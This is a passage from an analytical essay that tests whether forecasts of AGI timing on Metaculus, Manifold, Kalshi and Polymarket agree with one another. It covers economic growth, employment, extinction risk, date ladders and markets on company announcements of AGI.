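A forecaster can read every criterion and still choose an early date because they expect Metaculus to accept something close enough. The text of the general AI question partly supports this expectation, since it allows a "sufficiently similar" Turing test if Metaculus's administrators consider it well designed, and it allows the equivalent of the model car. In both cases a single demonstration is enough.

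The weak AGI question is less open to interpretation, because it specifies the game, the number of rooms and the hours of play. The blog post about Operator nevertheless calls the question "resolved in spirit". Operator had finished a simple platform game that the author built for it, after several failed attempts and some advice about a ladder. The author concluded that AI now met the original intention of the *Montezuma's Revenge* criterion, but admitted that Operator would struggle with the real game. A forecaster who expects Metaculus to resolve the question on the same basis would forecast a very early date.

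Manifold's weak AGI market could resolve "yes" without anyone running the silver Turing test, its creator said, if the creator and a majority of industry experts thought a system qualified. The creator expected to see weak AGI by the end of 2025 but bet on "no", doubting that the experts would recognise it.

Metaculus's past decisions don't suggest that it will waive the Atari game in the weak AGI question. When the Loebner Prize and the Winograd contests left it without a usable result, it resolved the questions as ambiguous instead of deciding what AI could probably have done. It also resolved a benchmark question by romeodean (2024) as ambiguous. Those questions differ from the weak AGI question, though, because they depended on particular contests or published scores.

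Another possible reason for early dates is that Metaculus doesn't score forecasts on questions that it resolves as ambiguous. If nobody runs the weak AGI tests and Metaculus resolves the question that way, an early forecast won't hurt the forecaster's score. As with the gap question, forecasters can therefore consider only the futures in which Metaculus can resolve the question, and weak AGI will usually have an earlier date in those futures.

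## AGI dates compared with forecasts of economic transformation

General AI could arrive and leave economic growth unchanged. The general AI criteria require one system to pass some tests, but they don't require that the system be cheap, that employers buy it, or that regulators let it treat patients. So no ordering condition links the date of AGI to later growth, and someone can consistently expect general AI in 2030 and ordinary growth in 2035. A weaker test is to work out what one forecaster would have to believe about growth after AGI for all the published numbers to be right, and then check whether anyone believes it.

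### The Five Years After AGI series

Metaculus' *Five Years After AGI* (2024) is a series of 33 questions about what the world will look like then. Metaculus (2025) uses its general AI question as the threshold for AGI, so the five years begin with the system that passes the long Turing test and builds the model car. Unless a question indicates otherwise, forecasters should assume that AGI has not caused human extinction.

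The October 2026 copy of the question list from Metaculus, which may date from July, has these figures:

| Five years after AGI | Median | Quartiles | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| World real GDP growth per year | 7.41% | 3.38–11.6% | 35 |
| US employment-to-population ratio | 39.7% | 17.7–55.6% | 28 |
| World GDP per person, biological humans only | $25,700 | $19,000–36,200 | 18 |
| World GDP per person, including digital humans | $23,800 | $17,900–33,700 | 17 |
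| Share of people in extreme poverty | 6.47% | 3.19–8.26% | 35 |

At 7.41% a year, the world economy would double in just under ten years. The employment forecast is more dramatic, because about 60% of American adults have jobs today and a fall to 39.7% would mean that roughly a third of those jobs had gone.

The two forecasts of GDP per person are in the order they should be. One also counts digital humans, so it divides the same output among at least as many people. Each of its three percentiles should therefore be no higher than the other forecast's, and all three are lower.

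The median on Metaculus' *Five years after AGI, what will be the world's real average annual* growth question used to be higher, at 9.27% in October 2024 and 9.45% in June 2025. The upper quartile has since halved, from 23.3% to 11.6%. On Metaculus' *Five years after AGI, what will be world GDP per capita* (2024), the upper quartile fell from $52,700 in February 2025 to the $36,200 in the table. Over the past year the general AI date moved 31 months earlier, so AGI now looks closer but less economically important. Forecasters may have decided that a system could pass the tests without being much use to employers. But only three people joined the growth question after June 2025, and with 35 forecasters the seven most recent forecasts carry half the weight, so a few new or updated forecasts could account for the whole change.

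The growth question is also due to close and resolve on 1 January 2036. About half the probability in the general AI forecast falls after November 2030, and in those futures the fifth year after general AI arrives ends after the closing date. Metaculus could extend the question, but a forecaster who assumes the date will hold will consider only futures with early AGI, which probably have faster growth than the rest.

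### Forecasts of explosive growth

Several questions use 30% growth in a single year as the threshold for an economic explosion. The conditional one, Metaculus' *If human-level artificial intelligence is developed, will World GDP grow* (2020), is about whether growth will reach that threshold in any of the 15 years after such AI is developed. In October 2025 it stood at 58%, with 174 forecasters. In the series, growth above 11.6% has only a one-in-four chance, but both forecasts can be right because the explosion could come as late as the tenth year.

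The unconditional forecasts have a more serious problem. Their medians and quartiles disagree about the same event:

- On Metaculus' *In which year will the world's real GDP first exceed 130%* (2020) of its previous peak, the median in autumn 2025 was January 2055 and the lower quartile was December 2035, with 114 forecasters.
- On Metaculus' *Will Bryan Caplan win his bet* (2024), 43 forecasters gave an 85% chance in November 2025 that this would not happen by January 2043.
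- On Metaculus' *What will the maximum world real GDP growth in percentage points be*, which covers the fastest-growing year of this century, the median in August 2026 was 11.3% and the upper quartile 28.9%, with 52 forecasters.

A 25% chance by the end of 2035 and a 15% chance by the start of 2043 can't both be right. If probability is spread evenly between the date question's lower quartile and median, the chance by the start of 2043 is about 34%, more than twice as high. The third forecast implies a chance of just under 25% that growth will reach 30% in at least one year this century, while the date question gives 50% by 2055.

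If a minority of forecasters are sure of an explosion, the first conflict could arise because Metaculus takes the median of forecasts on yes/no questions but presumably averages forecasts of dates. This can't explain the second conflict, because Metaculus should average the forecasts on both questions. More likely causes are that different people forecast on each question and that the copies were made most of a year apart.

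The bet is between the economist Bryan Caplan and Matthew Barnett, who also wrote the conditional question. In *Explosive Growth Bet*, Caplan agrees to pay Barnett the value of $2,000 of shares bought in July 2023 if the explosion happens by 2043. If it doesn't, Barnett pays him the value of $500 of the same shares. Assuming money would be equally useful in either case, Barnett can expect a profit only if the probability of an explosion is above 20%, so Metaculus's 15% favours Caplan.

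Play-money traders on Manifold favour Barnett's view. Manifold's market on whether the world economy will grow by more than 30% in a single year before 2043 stood at 45% in July 2025, and the same page shows 36% for a version ending in 2040. Versions with earlier deadlines stood at 25% for 2035, in May 2025, and 3% for 2027, in July. These prices rise with the deadline, as they should, and the 2035 price is close to the lower quartile on Metaculus's date question. One commenter on the 2035 market called tripled growth "preposterous", and another user replied that some people expect an intelligence explosion.

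### From AGI dates to the chance of an explosion

The law of total probability connects these forecasts, with one term for each possible arrival date of human-level AI and one for futures without it by 2043. The calculation needs a few assumptions:

1. General AI, in Metaculus's sense, counts as human-level AI.
2. The 58% applies whenever AI arrives, and spreads evenly over the 15 years, so each year adds about 3.9 percentage points.
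3. Without general AI there is no explosion.
4. Within each quarter of the 2026 general AI forecast, AI arrives on the latest date. This makes the result too low, if anything. The last quarter has no latest date, so it counts as arriving after 2043.

| Arrival of general AI | Chance | Years left until 2043 | Chance of explosion by 2043 | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 March 2028 | 25% | 14.8 | 57% | 14.3% |
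| 8 November 2030 | 25% | 12.2 | 47% | 11.7% |
| October 2036 | 25% | 6.2 | 24% | 6.0% |
| After 2043 or never | 25% | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| **Total** | **100%** | | | **32%** |

The result is close to the 34% from the date question but about twice the 15% from the question on Caplan's bet. The AGI dates therefore agree fairly well with the first growth forecast and badly with the second.

Much of the gap depends on the first assumption and on the age of the figures. The 58% and the 15% date from autumn 2025, when the general AI median was 31 months later than it is now. Moving every arrival date in the table 31 months later lowers the total to about 24%, and moving them five years later lowers it to about 17%. Someone who thinks human-level AI will take a few years longer than a system that passes Metaculus's tests could therefore accept all three forecasts, or nearly. Manifold puts the probability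 that those tests are too weak at 76%, which suggests that this view is common, although very few people have traded in that market.

The 58% is also a median. Matthew_Barnett's question had a median of 57% and a mean of 51.7% in a copy from September 2024. Using the mean would reduce the 32% to about 29%.

Timing matters even more. If every explosion came in the fifteenth year after AI arrived, only AI that arrived by the start of 2028 could cause one by 2043, and the total would be under 14.5%. That view is coherent, but forecasters on a related question generally expect a shorter delay. Metaculus' *How many years before (or after) AGI is developed* concerns the first year in which world GDP is 25% above every earlier year. In October 2025 its median was 3.36 years after AGI, with quartiles of −1.59 and 13.7. People who think such growth will never happen may have skipped the question or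 left that possibility out of their forecasts, which would make the forecast look too confident.

The lower quartile also casts doubt on the assumption that there is no explosion without AGI, since it gives a one-in-four chance that 25% growth comes at least a year and a half before AGI. This could happen if AI automates most office work while robots still can't build the car. Roodman (2026) gives a different reason for doubt in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*. He fits a statistical model to the long history of world output, using no forecasts about AI, and gets a growth explosion in a median year of 2047. Allowing for explosions without AGI would raise the 32% and make the forecast on Caplan's bet harder to defend.

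### Transformative AI and jobs

"Transformative AI" usually means AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. An early copy of Metaculus' *When will we have transformative AI?* (2023) showed a median of November 2039, with an 11.7% probability of a date after 2100. By autumn 2025 the median was May 2042, nine years after the general AI median at the time and almost 13 years before the median for a year of 30% growth. People who think AI will be able to do most work long before it transforms the economy would give medians in this order, although the difference between two medians isn't the median wait between the events.

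Forecasts about jobs are harder to compare, because the median can look mild even when there is a large chance of severe job losses. Metaculus' *Introducing the Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* reports that forecasters expect US employment to be about 3% lower by 2035, while official projections show growth of about 3%. They expect the occupations most exposed to AI to shrink by 17.2% and the least exposed to grow by 4.6%. A 3% loss seems far too small next to forecasts that the employment ratio will fall by a third within five years of AGI and that AGI has about a 50% chance of arriving by November 2030.

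But the two forecasts can be consistent if job losses don't reverse. By late 2035, AGI has existed for at least five years in half of all futures, and in three-quarters of those the employment ratio is below 55.6%. So in 37.5% of all futures, employment has fallen by perhaps 4% or more, after allowing for population growth. For the median loss to be 3%, another 12.5% of all futures must have losses of at least 3%. It is easy to believe that this many would come from the futures where AGI arrived later or not at all.

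The lower quartile is a better test. The ratio is below 39.7% in a quarter of all futures, so a coherent crowd should put the lower quartile for employment in 2035 at a loss of around 30%. If the Metaculus question *What will the percent change in the US employment levels be* has a lower quartile of, say, −10%, its 41 forecasters either expect AGI later than the general AI crowd does or expect it to destroy fewer jobs.

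Kalshi offers little comparable data. *AI Employment Futures*, a personal page that models the labour market, uses data on Kalshi contracts for unemployment in 2026, with $189,000 traded. It mentions contracts for 2029 but leaves them out of the model as too poorly grounded. Unemployment figures also omit people who stop looking for work, so they could stay low even if the employment ratio collapsed.

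### Slow diffusion or incoherence

The growth forecast looks strangest beside the short forecast gap between weak AGI and superintelligence, which had a median of 28.1 months. Interpolating between that median and the upper quartile gives about a 60% chance that superintelligence arrives within five years of weak AGI. If weak AGI comes before general AI, the chance that superintelligence exists five years after general AI is at least as high. The series gives a 75% chance that growth at that point is no more than 11.6%. These probabilities add up to 135%, so anyone who accepts both must give at least a 35% chance that superintelligence exists and growth is 11.6% or less.

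Many economists would find that world believable. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, surveyed 69 economists, along with AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In their "rapid" scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030 and does them as cheaply and reliably as people do now. Even then, the median economist forecast US growth of only 3.3% a year in the late 2020s and 3.5% in the late 2040s. The AI experts' median for the late 2040s was 5.3%. By these standards, the 7.41% on Metaculus is high.

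The reason economists gave most often was slow and uneven diffusion. Electricity, cars and personal computers all took decades to affect productivity measurably. Others mentioned shortages of energy and chips, an ageing population, trade wars, and possible social unrest after mass job losses.

These answers were also checked for coherence more carefully than a platform's can be. Karger and colleagues compared each person's forecasts under the different scenarios with that person's overall forecast, and invited people to revise any that didn't fit. The group's published figures pass a rough version of the same test. For labour force participation in 2050, the economists' median forecasts were 59.2% after slow AI progress, 55.0% after rapid progress and 58.3% overall. On average, they gave slow progress a probability of 38.6%, moderate progress 47.4% and rapid progress 14.0%. If medians behaved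 like means, the forecast for moderate progress would have to be about 58.5% to match the overall figure, which is between the forecasts for slow and rapid progress, as expected.

The opposite view is that AI able to do every job makes slow growth close to impossible. Barnett argues that factories can make computer hardware much faster than people can raise children, so an AI workforce could expand very quickly. *Forecasts of AI growth extended* (2025) summarises simulations by Korinek and Suh in which full automation within 20 years raises growth to about 18% a year. Karger and colleagues also cite Erdil and Besiroglu, who put roughly even odds on explosive growth by 2100 if AI can broadly replace human labour, which is close to Metaculus's 58%. People who hold this view find superintelligence with 7% growth plausible only if the superintelligence is new, secret or tightly restricted.

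Each growth forecast has supporters, but they are mostly different people. An economist who expects decades of slow diffusion should reject the 58%, and someone who agrees with Barnett should reject the 7.41%. One person could reasonably hold both by expecting adoption to take several years and growth to explode in, for example, year twelve. But that view is narrower than either of the popular ones, and it doesn't fit well with the forecast that 25% growth will follow AGI within about three years. Most likely, the questions have attracted forecasters with different theories of growth. Karger and colleagues found the same kind of division among experts, whose disagreements about the long-run economy came mainly from what they thought capable AI would do, and less from how soon they expected it.

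### Extinction and existential risk

The October 2026 list gives a 1% chance that humans will be extinct five years after AGI, based on 168 forecasters. Metaculus' *How does the level of existential risk posed by AGI depend* (2022), which asks for a separate estimate for each period in which AGI might arrive, gives much higher figures. In a copy from November 2025, the risk was 50% if AGI arrives in 2025–2029, 28% for the 2030s, 16% for 2040–2059 and 15% for the rest of the century.

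Another total-probability calculation turns these into one figure:

1. General AI has about a 42% chance of arriving before 2030, by interpolation in the 2026 forecast. At 50% risk, this contributes 21 points.
2. It has a 33% chance of arriving between then and October 2036. At 28%, this contributes 9 points.
3. The other 25% contributes between 4 and 7 points, depending on the decade, if AGI arrives before 2100.

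The total is 34–37%, more than thirty times the extinction forecast. It is sensitive to small changes in opinion. A month earlier, Metaculus showed 40% for 2025–2029, with 104 forecasters, and using that figure lowers the total to 30–34%.

The two questions cover different periods. The arrival-time question grew out of *Forecasting thread* (2022), which invited estimates of AI-caused existential catastrophe for each arrival period, with no five-year limit. One participant gave risks from 65% down to 45%, weighted them by the chance of each period, and got 50.45% overall. A catastrophe 20 years after AGI arrives counts in the thread but not in the series. The delay could well be that long, since a related question on the page for *Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?* (will_aldred, 2024) has a median of February 2046 for the death of the last human, if AI causes extinction before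 2300.

The longer period can't explain much, though, because the extra decades seem to add almost nothing to the forecast. In October 2025, the same page showed a 2% chance that AI would reduce the human population below 5,000 before 2100, and the five-year extinction forecast was also 2% at the time.

If the forecasts are coherent at all, most of the difference must therefore come from the definition of the catastrophe. An existential catastrophe includes outcomes in which people survive but permanently lose control of their future. Someone who accepts the 2% and the 34% has to put at least 32 percentage points on catastrophes that leave more than 5,000 people alive in 2100. Some people do expect AI to disempower humanity without killing it, but 32 points to 2 is a very lopsided split. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* gives some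 evidence that definitions matter. Two groups who disagreed about AI risk came closer together when they considered the next thousand years and a wider range of bad outcomes.

Scoring incentives also push the extinction forecast down. If humanity goes extinct, no one will be left to lose points for having said 1%, so a forecaster who cares only about their score should answer close to zero whatever they believe. This incentive is weaker for catastrophes with survivors. Forecasters on the arrival-time question are unlikely to be motivated by points either, since it isn't due to resolve until 2125. The tournament behind *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* dealt with this by rewarding people on long-run questions for predicting what other skilled forecasters would answer, which could be scored immediately.

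The organiser of the Metaculus series evidently didn't share the crowd's view of extinction. In the announcement, *'Five Years After AGI' Focus Week happening over at Metaculus*, he put his probability of doom at around 60% and advised readers to look at forecasters' reasoning before giving much weight to certain long-term predictions. The economic forecasts assume that humanity survives. That assumption changes almost nothing for someone who expects a 1% chance of extinction, but for someone whose 60% is mostly extinction, a forecast of 7.41% growth describes fewer than half of the futures in which AGI arrives.

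## Inconsistent AGI prices within and between markets

Prices in "AGI" markets differ widely, for several reasons. Two prices on the same date ladder can contradict each other. Two markets that define AGI differently can disagree without either being wrong, because one version of AGI may be easier to build. When two platforms use the same definition, any remaining difference should come from their traders or from how each platform turns trades into a number.

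### The same event at different dates

The Manifold user RemNi created the date ladder that in early 2025 priced AGI at 14% before 2026 and 57% before 2029. To count as AGI, a system must in theory be able to perform any intellectual task a person can, and it must learn quickly and from experience. Someone must also announce it publicly before the deadline.

Each year has its own market and its own traders, so nothing automatically prevents a later deadline from being priced below an earlier one. The pages in the series list each other's prices, so readers can check. The 2025 columns below come from Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2030?*, *Will we get AGI before 2032?*, *Will we get ASI before 2031?* and *Will we get AGI before 2036?*. The 2026 prices come from Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2027?* and *Will we get AGI before 2028?*, both on 9 May, and *Will we get AGI before 2029?*,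 on 18 April.

| AGI before | 9 April 2025 | 13 April 2025 | 17 April 2025 | 7 June 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 17% | 13% | 11% | 14% | 3% |
| 2028 | 34% | 32% | 29% | 33% | 15% |
| 2029 | 52% | 56% | 48% | 48% | 29% |
| 2030 | 61% | 61% | 60% | 56% | – |
| 2031 | 66% | 66% | 63% | 65% | – |
| 2032 | 69% | 69% | 68% | 71% | – |
| 2033 | 69% | 68% | 69% | 72% | – |
| 2034 | 73% | 73% | 73% | 72% | – |

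On 13 April 2025, Manifold's price for AGI before 2033 was one point lower than its price for AGI before 2032, which is inconsistent because any AGI that arrives before 2032 also arrives before 2033. Four days later those two prices were back in order, but AGI was at 79% before 2038 and 78% before 2039. At the displayed prices, a trader could have bought "yes" for 2039 at 78 and "no" for 2038 at 21, paying 99 for shares that return at least 100. Manifold displays whole percentages, so the actual gap could have been anywhere from almost zero to almost two points.

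Prices can also be implausible even when they are in the right order. On 17 April, the ladder's prices implied a 1% chance of AGI arriving during 2032, 4% during 2033 and 1% during 2034. The implied chance of AGI arriving in each of those years, if it hadn't arrived earlier, was 3%, then 13%, then 4%. Rounding may exaggerate the jump, but it's hard to imagine anyone believing in it. It's more likely that a few people traded in one year's market without looking at the ones beside it.

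The spring 2026 prices are in order and much lower than a year earlier. Some of the fall in the 2028 price, from 47% in early 2025 to 15%, comes from 2025 ending without AGI. Removing the 14% for 2025 from the early forecasts and rescaling the rest would have lowered the price to 38%. The other 23 points are a change of opinion. The Metaculus median date for general AI also moved later, from April 2030 (as of February 2025) to February 2033 (as of June 2026).

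Traders with real money also leave prices out of order. PredictMarketCap's *Will any company announce that it has achieved Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)* lists Kalshi odds for 28 March 2026 of 51% before April 2028 but only 48% before July 2028. If both prices were available, buying "no" for April and "yes" for July would have cost 97 cents together and paid at least a dollar. But listed odds can reflect old trades, so the prices may not have been available. Buyers would also have had to wait about two years for a profit of three cents, less fees.

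### AGI and superintelligence

RemNi also made a ladder for artificial superintelligence (ASI). The definition is a system that surpasses people in "virtually all" cognitive domains, including scientific creativity and social skills. Almost any system that meets it would also be AGI, so the ordering condition applies apart from a small loophole in "virtually". On 17 April 2025, the prices satisfied it everywhere:

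| Before | AGI | ASI | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 11% | 6% | 5 |
| 2028 | 29% | 8% | 21 |
| 2029 | 48% | 13% | 35 |
| 2030 | 60% | 24% | 36 |
| 2031 | 63% | 33% | 30 |
| 2032 | 68% | 41% | 27 |
| 2033 | 69% | 47% | 22 |
| 2034 | 73% | 50% | 23 |
| 2035 | 74% | 54% | 20 |
| 2036 | 76% | 59% | 17 |

AkramChoudhary, a trader commenting on Manifold, read the ladders as giving a median of 2028 for AGI and 2033 for ASI, and couldn't see why people expected a five-year gap. The trader argued that AGI could automate AI research and shorten the gap to one year. The medians matched prices in April 2025 but not a year later, when the price of AGI before 2029 had fallen to 29%.

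The complete ladders rule out AkramChoudhary's view, though the medians alone can't settle the question. If ASI always followed AGI within a year, ASI before 2031 would have to be at least as likely as AGI before 2030. But ASI before 2031 was priced at 33% and AGI before 2030 at 60%, so the prices imply at least a 27% chance that ASI doesn't follow AGI within a year.

We can also estimate the average wait from the table, where each difference is the probability that AGI exists on that date but ASI doesn't. Adding these up from the start of 2027 to the start of 2036 gives an average of about two years and three months with AGI but no ASI, or about three years counting only futures in which AGI arrives before 2036. If ASI always came within a year, the first figure could be no more than nine months. Someone who agrees with AkramChoudhary would therefore expect to profit by buying ASI, selling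 AGI, or both.

One commenter agreed that five years was too long, but said shortages of data and energy could cause delays. Another expected the race to superintelligence to need a huge expansion of hardware and government support. Some traders may also have a more extreme event in mind than the one RemNi defined. In the comments on Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2026?*, a user called dreev described ASI as "incomprehensible machine gods", and another trader objected that this clearly wasn't the definition.

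Metaculus' 28.1-month median looks even shorter compared with these ladders, because it covers the time from weak AGI to a superintelligence that must also be able to cook and play football. But the figures don't strictly conflict, because the Metaculus figure is a median and the other is an average.

### Different definitions of AGI

dreev has a market of his own, Manifold's *In what specific year will we hit AGI?* Its standard is a "drop-in remote worker". Anyone hiring for a remote job should generally prefer the AI, leaving aside legal, ethical and public relations reasons to choose a person. The AI doesn't need a body, but it does have to be worth its cost. If it is both slower and more expensive than a human worker, it doesn't count.

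The answers are exact years, so their probabilities should add up to 100% and don't have to rise with the date. dreev edited the title to make this clearer, because traders who read the answers as cumulative would have bid "2035+" far too high.

Traders disagreed about whether this standard is easier to meet than RemNi's. One thought it was, because a system could do a programmer's job without learning quickly from experience. Another replied that replacing remote workers in general would very likely require that kind of learning. In November 2025, a moderator made dreev's market the baseline for RemNi's. RemNi's market for a given deadline resolves "no" if AGI has not arrived by then according to dreev's market, but could still resolve either way if it has.

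Under that rule, RemNi's price for any deadline shouldn't exceed the sum of dreev's prices for all the years up to then. At spring 2026 prices, dreev's answers for 2026 and 2027 should add up to at least 15%, or at least 29% with 2028 included. A lower total would be incoherent, but a higher one could just mean that traders think RemNi's definition is stricter.

RemNi's prices fell before the new rule, so the rule doesn't explain the drop. The price of AGI before 2027 went from 14% in June 2025 to 6% by Manifold's copy of 13 September, seven weeks before the rule. It was 5% on Manifold the following February.

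A ladder by another user, AdamK, had a much higher price for the same deadline. AdamK's Manifold market, *By which years will AGI be released (Hendrycks definition >95%)?*, uses a definition by the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, who compare a system with a well-educated adult in ten equally weighted areas such as reasoning, memory and mathematics. To count, a system must score above 95% overall and be available to customers. On 30 October 2025, the prices were 19% before 2027, 26% before 2028, 35% before 2029, 42% before 2030, 60% before 2032 and 70% before 2035. The prices rise with later deadlines, as they should, but the price for before 2027 is 13 points above RemNi's 6%.

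Definitions explain some of this, since matching a well-educated adult is easier than being able to do anything that any human mind can do. But the test is still demanding. Each area is worth ten points, and a system that scores above 95% loses fewer than five overall, so it has to earn more than half the marks in every area. Accepting both prices means believing that if such a system is on sale before 2027, there is at least a two-thirds chance that it still isn't AGI by RemNi's definition, which seems too high.

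The 19% also looks high by AdamK's own standard. GPT-4 scored 27%, and GPT-5, released 29 months later, scored 58%, a gain of 31 points. At that pace, the next 37 points would take until about July 2028. Progress could speed up, but the pace would have to more than double to gain those points by the end of 2026.

AdamK's market had only 11 traders, against 288 in RemNi's, and some may have misread it. The title says "by" 2027, which could mean by the end of that year. AdamK clarified on 17 October that it meant before the year began, and the trader who had asked is listed as having sold "yes" shares. RemNi's price for AGI by the end of 2027 was 33% in June 2025 and 15% the next May, so 19% would have been unremarkable for that later deadline. A few points of the difference probably come from the definitions, and the rest from the small number of traders and their confusion about the deadline.

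Different definitions can also produce nearly the same number. In March 2025, Manifold traders put the chance of weak AGI by the end of that year at 29%, and the Metaculus quartiles from the previous December implied about 28%. But Manifold's market depended on the opinion of industry experts, while Metaculus required success at the Atari game. Traders who expected the experts to be lenient should have given a higher figure than Metaculus, so the match may be partly a coincidence.

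In 2026, Metaculus's probability of general AI was higher than RemNi's probability of AGI, at least for early dates. Metaculus had a 25% chance by 26 March 2028, while interpolating between RemNi's spring prices gives 18%. People often explain the difference between Manifold and Metaculus by robotics, since Metaculus's general AI has to build a model car and RemNi's AGI doesn't, but that requirement should make Metaculus's probability lower. Metaculus's exams and programming tests may be easier than RemNi's "any intellectual task", and none of them requires learning from experience. The dates of the figures probably matter more, because the Metaculus figure is at least two months newer than RemNi's prices, and Metaculus's median date for general AI had become more than two years earlier since June.

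Smaller markets add further definitions of AGI but little information. Manifold's *Will AI achieve AGI (Artificial General Intelligence) by 2030?* requires, among other things, expert performance in at least five domains. It stood at 50% on 9 May 2026, after ten people had traded a total of Ṁ291. With so little trading, 50% may be close to the opening price. Another Manifold market leaves the definition of AGI to respondents in future polls. Its traders have to forecast public opinion as well as technology, so no other market puts a firm limit on its price.

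In late 2025, The Information reported that Manifold's traders considered it a coin flip whether AGI would come before or after 2036. The article doesn't name the market, so the figure could mean several things. RemNi's ladder had AGI before 2036 at 76% in April 2025, so if the reporter used that, traders had lowered their estimate by about 26 percentage points. Manifold's prominent AGI countdown uses a demanding Turing test, and Metaculus's median for a similar test was May 2029 in October 2025. If the reporter used the countdown, the two platforms differed by about seven years. The reporter may instead have used Manifold's copy of the Metaculus general AI question, in which case "coin flip" is a misreading, because that market's price is an average date, not a median.

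### The same definition on two platforms

The user Tetraspace's copy of the Metaculus question gives the cleanest comparison between the platforms. It also copies the Metaculus resolution rules. A direct demonstration resolves the question, as does a confident and credible statement from the developers that their system meets the criteria. Otherwise, the question's author and two AI experts can decide by majority vote.

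Probably in April 2026, Tetraspace's Manifold market had an expected date of 2036.38, or about May 2036. Metaculus's latest median is November 2030, five and a half years earlier. About two years of that gap arise because the two figures are from different months. Metaculus's median was September 2032 in March 2026 and February 2033 in June, so it was near the end of 2032 when the Manifold market's expected date was in 2036.

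The other three and a half years separate Metaculus's median from Manifold's mean, so the two forecasts may not disagree at all. If the earlier half of Metaculus's April forecast was spread evenly from then until the end of 2032, it averaged about mid-2029. For the whole forecast to match Manifold's mean of 2036.38, the later half would have to average 2043, about ten years after the median. That is quite ordinary for this question, since in the latest copy the upper quartile is six years after the median and a quarter of the probability is later still. If Metaculus's forecasters put much probability near 2100, their mean could even be later than Manifold's.

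This comparison should make the raw dates less worrying, but it can't show that the two forecasts closely agree. Only 23 people had traded on Manifold, and a different guess about the latest 25% of the Metaculus probability distribution would move its mean by several years.

Kalshi, Polymarket and Manifold have all had markets on whether OpenAI will announce AGI. In early 2025, the price of an announcement that year was 24% on Kalshi and 27% on Polymarket. On Manifold's *Will OpenAI claim that it has achieved AGI in 2025?*, a single bet of Ṁ500 moved the price from 23% to 15%. Manifold's rule was, if anything, the loosest of the three, because a claim by a top executive such as Sam Altman would count, so its price should have been at least as high as the others. But a market that moves eight points on one play-money bet isn't strong evidence of a real disagreement.

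The real-money prices have stayed fairly close. In late 2025, The Information gave a range of 11% to 15% across Kalshi and Polymarket for an announcement in 2026. On 3 April 2026, Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?*, a crypto wallet's page for the Kalshi contract, showed 15%. Polymarket's price was 19 cents on 25 April, according to Orrery's *OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI before 2027?*, and 12% on 3 June, according to ClearMarket's *Will OpenAI announce it has achieved AGI before 2027?*

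A four-point difference in April is small, given that the prices are three weeks apart. Polymarket's price had also fallen 2.5 points in the week before, and its trading volume over the previous day was only $6. The contracts may also settle differently. Kalshi verifies the outcome with OpenAI, while Polymarket relies on a consensus of reports. ClearMarket grades Polymarket's rules C because they name several sources but no way to resolve disagreements between them. If Altman told an interviewer that OpenAI had "basically" built AGI, one platform might pay out while the other didn't.

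### Announcing AGI and achieving it

Kalshi's title asks when OpenAI will "achieve" AGI, but the rules require only that OpenAI announces it. The contract's legal name is more accurate. CFTC's *Designated Contract Market Products* (2024), a record kept by the US regulator of derivatives, lists it as "Will OpenAI claim to have achieved AGI by date?" A trader who reads only the title could make an expensive mistake, because traders consistently consider the announcement much likelier than AGI itself:

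| When | Deadline | OpenAI announces AGI | AGI on RemNi's ladder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | End of 2025 | 24–27% | 14% |
| Late 2025 | End of 2026 | 11–15% | 6% (September) |
| April–June 2026 | End of 2026 | 12–19% | 3% (May) |
| April–May 2026 | End of 2027 | 26% | 15% |

These prices can all be right if OpenAI might announce AGI without having it. In early 2025, even if OpenAI were certain to build AGI first and announce it immediately, that would account for only 14 percentage points of the probability of an announcement. At least another 10 to 13 points would have to come from announcements of something that RemNi's definition excludes. If OpenAI had only a 50% chance of being first, such announcements would have to account for 17 to 20 points.

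That is plausible because OpenAI applies its own definition of AGI. Manifold's *Will OpenAI hint at [read description] or claim to have AGI* quotes that definition as a highly autonomous system that outperforms people at "most economically valuable work", and OpenAI's board decides when the company has one. Doing "most" valuable work is a lower standard than doing every intellectual task. A company competing for customers and investors also has a reason to describe its product generously.

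OpenAI's contract with Microsoft used to give OpenAI reasons both to declare AGI and to wait. Microsoft's licence excluded AGI, so declaring it could have freed OpenAI's technology from the licence. But the companies had reportedly agreed to define AGI as a system able to generate at least $100 billion in profits, which put an official declaration years away. That arrangement appears to have ended in April 2026 (Value The Markets, *Impact of the AGI Agreement Termination on Microsoft and OpenAI*). Polymarket's price fell from 19% to 12% between late April and early June. The shorter time left in the year would account for about three of those seven points. The end of the agreement may have contributed to the rest, but the market is so thin that a few sellers could also have caused it.

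The Kalshi contract on any company announcing AGI shows a larger difference. It priced an announcement before 2029 at 56%, and three weeks later RemNi's ladder priced AGI before 2029 at 29%. The announcement should be likelier, because RemNi's AGI also has to be public and a company will probably build it. Together the prices imply at least a 27% chance that a company announces AGI before 2029 and nothing meets RemNi's definition by then. If AGI doesn't arrive before 2029, they imply at least a 38% chance that some company will have announced it anyway.

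Even that figure may be too low if Kalshi applies its rule literally. The rule covers any public or private company, so a press release from a start-up with no customers could qualify. Traders who price the market at 56% presumably either expect Kalshi to ignore such claims or haven't thought about them.

Prices are much lower when experts must also agree with the announcement. Manifold's *Will AI be officially recognized as ‘AGI’ (Artificial General Intelligence)* resolves "yes" only if a major lab announces AGI before 2028 and independent experts generally agree that the system has human-level competence. It stood at 12% on 9 May 2026, close to the 15% on RemNi's ladder for the same deadline and far below Kalshi's 51% for any company's announcement by the following April. The 12% comes from just 15 people and Ṁ449 of trading, but it is consistent with the other prices. Traders seem to expect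 most companies that announce AGI in the next few years to fail to convince the experts.

AGI could also come without an announcement. A trader on Manifold argued that once AI starts improving itself, labs will have stronger reasons to "go dark" so that competitors can't copy them. AGI built in secret would not trigger the Kalshi or Polymarket contracts, and it would not count on RemNi's ladder, whose definition requires a public announcement. RemNi's prices are therefore slightly lower than the probability that AGI will exist by each date.

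## Why arbitrage closes some gaps and leaves others

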